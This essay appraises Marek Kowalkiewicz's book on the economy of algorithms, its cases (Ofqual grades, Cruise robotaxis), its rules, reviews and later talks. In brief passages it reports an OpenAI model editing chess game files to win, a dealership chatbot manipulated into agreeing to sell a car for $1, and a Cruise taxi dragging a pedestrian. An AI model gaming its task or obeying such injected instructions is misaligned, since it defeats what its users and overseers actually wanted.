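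Ofqual abandoned the calculated grades the day after the protest on 16 August. Kowalkiewicz writes that it then relied only on the teachers' predictions, but according to Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020), each pupil received the higher of the teacher's grade and the calculated one. The few pupils whose calculated grade was higher therefore kept it. Ofqual's *An evaluation of centre assessment grades from summer 2020* found that average grades rose most at schools with weaker past results. Ofqual attributed this to grades at those schools having more room to rise, so the increase does not measure how much the calculation had disadvantaged them.

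### San Francisco's robotaxis

Ofqual withdrew its calculation for the whole country at once. The robotaxi case ended differently for the two companies involved, although QUT describes it as a single story in which San Francisco's driverless taxis were approved on 10 August 2023 and had to shut down after one hit a pedestrian 53 days later.

California's utilities regulator had in fact allowed two companies to charge for driverless rides throughout the city at any hour. They were Cruise, which General Motors controlled, and Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet. On 2 October a car with a human driver struck a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her, stopped, and dragged her about 20 feet as it pulled over. On 24 October the state's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits. It judged the cars unsafe and said the company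 had misrepresented safety information. Cruise stopped its driverless service nationwide, and General Motors ended its funding of the robotaxi business in December 2024.

Waymo kept its permits and continued operating. In a footnote to the 2025 Polish edition, Kowalkiewicz mentions Waymo's public service and the Robotaxi service that Tesla launched that year, but calls them tests in selected cities. That understates Waymo's progress, since it was already selling driverless rides in several American cities and opened in others, including Miami, early in 2026. The case is therefore mixed evidence about autonomous software in general, because one company's cars failed and its regulator lost confidence in it, while a rival offering the same service in the same streets grew.

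Pulling over is normally sensible after a collision. At the launch, Kowalkiewicz showed a video of an earlier, more comical incident, in which a Cruise car moved off while a policeman was trying to stop it. Cruise explained that the car was only moving to a safe place to stop. The police issued no citation, and Kowalkiewicz wondered who would have received one. After the October accident, the state acted against the company itself by taking away its permits.

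### Nine rules under three headings

The book's advice begins under the heading "Be the Minion Master", subtitled "Revenue Automation", which means having software bring in money with little human work. Kowalkiewicz's first rule is to automate relentlessly but mindfully, working out what is valuable in an organisation before automating the rest. When Walsh asked him to apply the rule to universities, he said they should automate enrolment and help students find courses, but leave conversations and human contact alone.

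In an undated LinkedIn post, Kowalkiewicz adds that removing the narrowest bottleneck in a process exposes another that is almost as narrow. Suppose a lender can receive 50 loan applications a day, check 10 and pay out 12. If software makes the checks instantaneous, the lender pays out 12 loans a day instead of 10, though the manager may have hoped for 50. Kowalkiewicz therefore recommends redesigning whole processes rather than automating single tasks.

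Kowalkiewicz's third rule is to empower your people, and his example is the steel fabricator. Both rules probably belong under the first heading, if the nine are spread evenly over the three chapters.

The second heading is "Be Relentlessly Curious", subtitled "Continuous Evolution". The Polish edition calls this chapter "Learn Faster than AI", which suggests it is about people keeping up with their tools as well as businesses revising what they offer. Datta mentions "stay curious" as one of the nine rules.

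The third is "Be Boldly Optimistic", and its subtitle, "Relationship Saturation", is the most obscure of the three. In marketing, saturation means that a product has reached nearly everyone who might buy it. Applied to relationships, it seems to mean using software to stay in touch with as many customers as possible, as often as is useful to them. Datta reports a related idea from the book, that the right algorithm may reduce the cost of winning one more customer to almost nothing.

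### Rules for firms and failures of oversight

All three subtitles describe what a business can gain, and the rules fit best where the business also bears the loss, as with the engineer's employer. A company that followed the third rule would have wanted to know about his programs and given him a reason to disclose them.

The first rule is less useful for the exams. Ofqual could have argued that it had automated mindfully, because it had chosen to keep grades comparable between schools and from year to year, and it did so fairly well. But the pupils valued grades that reflected their own work. Kowalkiewicz's rule is to protect what is valuable, but it doesn't specify whose values count when the organisation and the people it judges disagree. A rule for companies also wouldn't have been enough in San Francisco, where a state agency had to step in.

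Kowalkiewicz asks managers three questions in the Polish introduction that are more useful for such cases: can they explain to the board why a system made a particular decision, do they know when it may be wrong, and do they have a plan B? Ofqual could explain its calculation and had measured its errors. But it had no adequate plan B for a pupil whose result was plainly wrong, even though it already held a teacher's grade for every pupil. It was also late in explaining the model to outsiders. Dickens reported in *Ofqual predicts slightly better results this year* that Ofqual would withhold the full details until results day, partly so that nobody could work out their results early. Schools therefore could not try the finished method on their own pupils and object.

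Kowalkiewicz is more cautious about unsupervised algorithms than the slogan "automate relentlessly" suggests. He told the launch audience that he was "the last person to let any AI algorithm be autonomous". His warning about minions left alone to build a house applies well to the Amazon booksellers' programs but poorly to the exams, since Ofqual's staff were watching closely. Somebody also needed the authority and willingness to overrule the calculation in individual cases.

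Kowalkiewicz does not expect technical repairs to be enough. In one of his examples, Google's photo app labelled pictures of Black people as gorillas, and Google could not fix the fault and switched off the category. In another, a customer told an American car dealership's chatbot to agree to everything and call it legally binding, and the chatbot then agreed to sell a car for $1. He concludes that the whole system around an algorithm matters and that legislation must be part of the answer. He offers no general rule for dividing responsibility between the company that builds a system, the one that uses it and the person who relies on it.

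AI literacy is the remedy he proposes most often. He told QUT that everyone "from school students to senior citizens" needs to understand algorithms better, so that they neither take everything at face value nor avoid useful tools. His watch recommends a morning run based on how he slept, and he said he would probably be dead from exhaustion if he always followed its advice. His later talks extend the point to employment and management. In its announcement of his 2025 keynote, the conference organiser Masters & Robots presented irrelevance as a greater danger than losing one's job to AI. Schneider Electric's *When AI algorithms become economic agents* (2026) summarises a podcast with him, which includes a warning that thinking optimised for algorithms can erode judgment.

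Understanding algorithms helps most when a person has a choice. A runner can ignore a watch, and a shopper can check a price. A school-leaver in 2020 who understood Ofqual's grading formula would have known why she missed her grade, but knowing this would not have changed it. Her knowledge would have helped her only if she could use it in a protest, an appeal or an election.

Kowalkiewicz also recommends ChatGPT as a tutor that is available at any time. He concedes that it may now and then be 10% or 20% wrong, and thinks this is acceptable as long as the learner knows. But a beginner who knows this still can't tell which answers are wrong, and has to check them against a textbook or with a teacher.

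## How the book was received

Reviewers and readers mostly liked the book's stories, but several liked its nine rules less. Only a few people without ties to the author have published reasoned judgments of it. Much of the other attention is publicity or comes from his own talks.

### Reviews and readers

Datta reviewed the book on 19 February 2024, two weeks before it went on sale in Australia and Britain. He found it entertaining, thought-provoking and well written. One example he enjoyed was of a jogger who fell and lost consciousness in rural Georgia in midwinter. The jogger's Apple Watch phoned the emergency services with his coordinates, and they reached him in time to save him from dying of exposure. Datta also liked how Kowalkiewicz had taught himself to write a book. Kowalkiewicz read the acknowledgments in books he admired, worked out what their authors had done, and turned it into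 a procedure, which Datta concludes has worked.

Datta calls the book "speculative" and says that it "correctly asks more questions than it can answer". He means this partly as praise, because he thinks speculation is sensible when a technology's long-term effects are so hard to assess. Kowalkiewicz would probably dispute the word "speculative", although it fits the self-stocking refrigerator. In the UNSW Centre for Ideas recording of the Sydney launch, he tells the audience, "I don't talk about future in the book."

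Datta's sharper reservation is that the rules, apart from "stay curious", "could be mutable". He does not explain, but he may mean that advice about automation becomes outdated as the software changes, while curiosity stays useful. He does not examine the central thesis, and repeats the sequence of three economies as if it were settled. Most of the review retells cases, several inaccurately, so it is better evidence of how the book reads than of whether its claims are right.

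Sarah Daly, a co-founder of the CX Institute, a firm that sells training in customer experience, reviewed the book favourably on the firm's blog in January 2024. Her *Book Review* calls it "an unexpectedly delightful read for a book about technology". She takes more warnings from it than Datta does, especially about software that oversteps and undermines a customer's choice or privacy. Her examples are Amazon's Dash Button, an ordering device that she says Europe banned, and Amazon's assistant Alexa overcharging customers. She does not criticise the book, and the page ends with an advertisement for the firm's course.

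Two academic publications also reviewed the book. J. M. Carroll's review takes up a fifth of a page in the November 2024 issue of Choice, which reviews new titles for academic libraries. Deepa Kylasam Iyer's *Book Review* (2025) appeared in ILR Review, a journal of work and labour relations published at Cornell University. These reviews show that the book reached academic readers beyond business schools, though being reviewed does not imply approval.

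On Goodreads, 95 people have given Kowalkiewicz's book an average of just under 3.8 stars out of five. Fifty-seven gave it four or five stars, and nine gave it one or two. People who rate books online are not a fair sample of readers, but three of the 17 who wrote reviews made specific complaints about the end of the book. One called the last section "trite" and suspected that its lessons came from management texts, another found the last quarter boring, and a Polish reader compared the recommendations to a mail-order salesman's lecture. Two other reviewers liked the book's rules, which include "Build an army of digital minions".

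The reader who found the rules trite also makes the best objection on the page, which is that people who get used to digital minions may come to depend on them, just as people who once did sums in their heads now reach for a calculator. Kowalkiewicz's usual remedy, a better understanding of algorithms, does not solve this, because someone can understand a calculator and still forget how to do long division. The same reader accuses the book of a "gushing tone" that ignores human error. That criticism goes too far, because the book opens with the exam affair.

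Others found the book too commercial. One reader called the author "pro-business, hardly impartial", and another warned that the book was mostly for entrepreneurs and executives, although Kowalkiewicz considers two-thirds of it suitable for anyone. The reader who posted the longest review on the page says it was generated by Perplexity, an AI search tool, so its description of the book as "provocative and insightful" is not evidence of what any reader thought.

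The Polish translation has attracted little comment, and no review in the Polish press has been found. The reader who complained of the salesman's lecture also wrote in March 2026 that the book was quite readable, but wanted some anecdotes shortened and other topics developed further.

### Endorsements and the conversation with Toby Walsh

Bristol University Press prints nine endorsements, including some from people at Adobe, Apple and Siemens. Publishers collect such quotations to sell books and leave out unfavourable ones, so the endorsements cannot show what independent readers thought. The Polish edition adds a tenth, by Jowita Michalska, founder of the Polish education organisation Digital University. She says the book is as absorbing as reportage and recommends it to every leader, teacher and manager. She also describes algorithms as a mirror of people's intentions, which fits the book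 poorly because Ofqual did not intend the harm in the book's opening case.

Walsh's endorsement on the front cover calls the book a "down to earth tour". At the launch he declared as a conflict of interest that he and Kowalkiewicz shared an agent and a publisher. Kowalkiewicz thanked Walsh for helping him understand how to write a book. Walsh is also an adjunct professor at QUT, Kowalkiewicz's university. He was a friendly interviewer, but he pressed Kowalkiewicz on several difficult points.

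On the exam protests, Walsh asked whether an economy of algorithms would have people "out on the streets all the time". Kowalkiewicz replied that he hoped the book would help prevent this. He thinks people end up protesting partly because neither they nor the designers fully understand the limits of algorithms. He wants people and algorithms to work together, with neither doing everything.

Walsh instead said that even a perfect algorithm would have caused trouble, because a pupil's university place and job depended too heavily on school-leaving grades. Handing the grading to software, he said, made people feel how much depended on those grades. Kowalkiewicz agreed, and said that a similar idea, that automating something teaches people what matters to them about it, had come up throughout the book without his planning it.

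However, the two explanations call for different remedies, a point neither man pursued. Teaching people about algorithms should reduce the trouble if it comes from misunderstanding. If it comes from how much depends on one set of grades, universities would have to change how they admit students, and a public that understood the grading formula might protest more.

Walsh also asked whether people would one day build large businesses entirely out of digital minions. Kowalkiewicz said that some people were already trying, with organisations that put their rules for raising and investing money into software. He had earlier mentioned a theft of $2 billion from one such organisation. He said it had so far proved "pretty much impossible" to create one that lasts.

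When Walsh wondered whether better minions might eventually make people unnecessary, Kowalkiewicz replied that "we will always need humanity", at least to operate the off switch, because technology can go wrong in ways nobody can predict. Walsh recalled a cartoon about an autonomous plane in which a dog sits beside the pilot to bite him if he touches the controls. Kowalkiewicz gives a good reason to keep a person at the switch, but a company trying to cut costs may still decide not to pay for one.

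At the book's launch, Kowalkiewicz discussed the power of large technology companies. He put his hope in public institutions and saw encouraging developments in Europe. He was much less pleased with Australia, and compared its "interim" AI strategy to having an interim spouse. Walsh said education was also part of the answer, "and that begins by reading this book".

### Award, press and research

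The book won the technology category of the 2024 Australian Business Book Awards, according to the trade publication Books+Publishing's *'Leading Wellbeing' wins book of the year*. The overall prize went to Fleur Heazlewood's *Leading Wellbeing*, which also won two categories. The awards are for business people who have written about their own industry, and entrants must pay, as Australian Business Book Awards' *How to enter* explains. The field was therefore narrower than QUT suggests when it presents the book as the best Australian technology book of the year. The prize still reflects the judgment of outsiders, who come from publishing, bookselling and the subjects concerned. According to the Australian Business Book Awards, the judges work unpaid and don't judge any book in their category that they helped to produce.

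The Guardian covered Kowalkiewicz under the headline "I welcome our digital minions", a line he also used at the launch. His publisher and his university both mention that the website Thinkers360 listed him among its top 100 "thought leaders" in AI, but it did so in 2023, before the book came out. The phrase "international bestseller" is best treated as advertising, since Bristol University Press gives no sales figures for the book. It has 95 ratings on Goodreads, which would be few for an international bestseller, although Goodreads is a poor guide to sales.

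Business audiences have shown more interest in the book than researchers have. MIT's Center for Information Systems Research, which companies fund through memberships and sponsorship, offers its members a video of Kowalkiewicz's talk *The Rise of Digital Minions*. The talk draws on the book to describe how AI agents automate decisions and change roles within organisations. Schneider Electric, an energy-management company that sponsors the center, later interviewed him on its podcast.

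Researchers in AI safety and governance appear to cite the book rarely. Economists study the same subject but start from other material. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025), for instance, draws on the theory of the firm, work on pricing algorithms and a study of secret collusion between AI agents. Kowalkiewicz's book is a collection of stories for general readers, and it gives such researchers little to build on because it contains no model to extend and no data to reanalyse.

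### Talks and podcasts of 2025 and 2026

Kowalkiewicz kept the minions metaphor in his later talks, but he began to describe AI as stranger and more capable. In his 2025 talk *The Economy of Algorithms, AI and the Rise of the Digital Minions*, he calls it "alien intelligence". According to a summary by the Australian research firm ADAPT, he also questioned whether human intelligence should be the standard for judging AI. He had made a similar point in 2024, when he told Walsh that language models were a black box to him and might be creative in a very different way from people.

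Breen reports that Kowalkiewicz gave a new example, from chess, in his AUSCERT talk in May 2025. Researchers asked an OpenAI model to win a game, and it edited the game files when it was losing. Kowalkiewicz said the model had pursued the win people asked it for, "but in a way we didn't expect". This is better evidence of independent action than the Amazon price war, because nobody had told the chess model to alter the files.

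He also became more welcoming towards AI's mistakes. When Walsh asked in 2024 how businesses could stop chatbots from making things up, Kowalkiewicz said that technical fixes would be hard, at least in the short term. By 2025 he was telling audiences that invented answers, or "hallucinations", could be useful. "Every good strategy started as a hallucination in somebody's mind," he said at AUSCERT, where he described chief executives using them to stretch their thinking. This works in a strategy meeting, where everyone knows an idea is a proposal and can reject it, but an airline customer who asks about a bereavement fare has no warning that the answer may be invented.

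Somebody therefore has to sort the useful inventions from the harmful ones, and by April 2026 the cost of that work had become one of Kowalkiewicz's themes. Schneider Electric's summary of its podcast with him describes quality, trust and validation as the most expensive parts of producing anything with AI, even as the output becomes cheap. The summary gives no figures, but the book already contained a small example. Kowalkiewicz paid ten cents for GPT-3's paragraph and then had to look for evidence of the contracts it mentioned.

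In an undated podcast episode, *Substitution, augmentation, activation*, Kowalkiewicz objects to headlines in Axios and Fortune suggesting that people may be cheaper than AI. AI can replace a worker, help a worker, or do work that no person would have done, and he argues that asking whether a human would cost less makes sense only in the first case. He is right that a firm can't save a salary it would never have paid, but it still has to decide whether the extra work is worth the cost of the software and the checking.

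Kowalkiewicz's message about jobs is less clear. At AUSCERT he acknowledged that many translators had lost their livelihoods to AI, though he had a human translate his book into Polish. He also described cafés in Japan where people with severe disabilities work as baristas by operating robots remotely. That October, Masters and Robots' *How to Win When Machines Do the Heavy Lifting. Prof. Marek Kowalkiewicz* (2025) announced a podcast with him and traced his warning about irrelevance to the book. Translators who have lost their work might see little difference between becoming irrelevant and losing a job.

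Kowalkiewicz's position has changed most clearly on competition. In the book's best-known cases, software shops, sets prices or grades pupils for somebody else. According to Schneider Electric, he now warns executives that their next competitor may be "a swarm of small players—or AI agents—coordinating at scale". Small firms using agents could plausibly compete in this way, since each would still have an owner to sign contracts and answer for mistakes. A swarm of only agents would be much closer to the businesses without people that he had told Walsh were almost impossible to sustain, and Schneider Electric gives no example of one that has succeeded.
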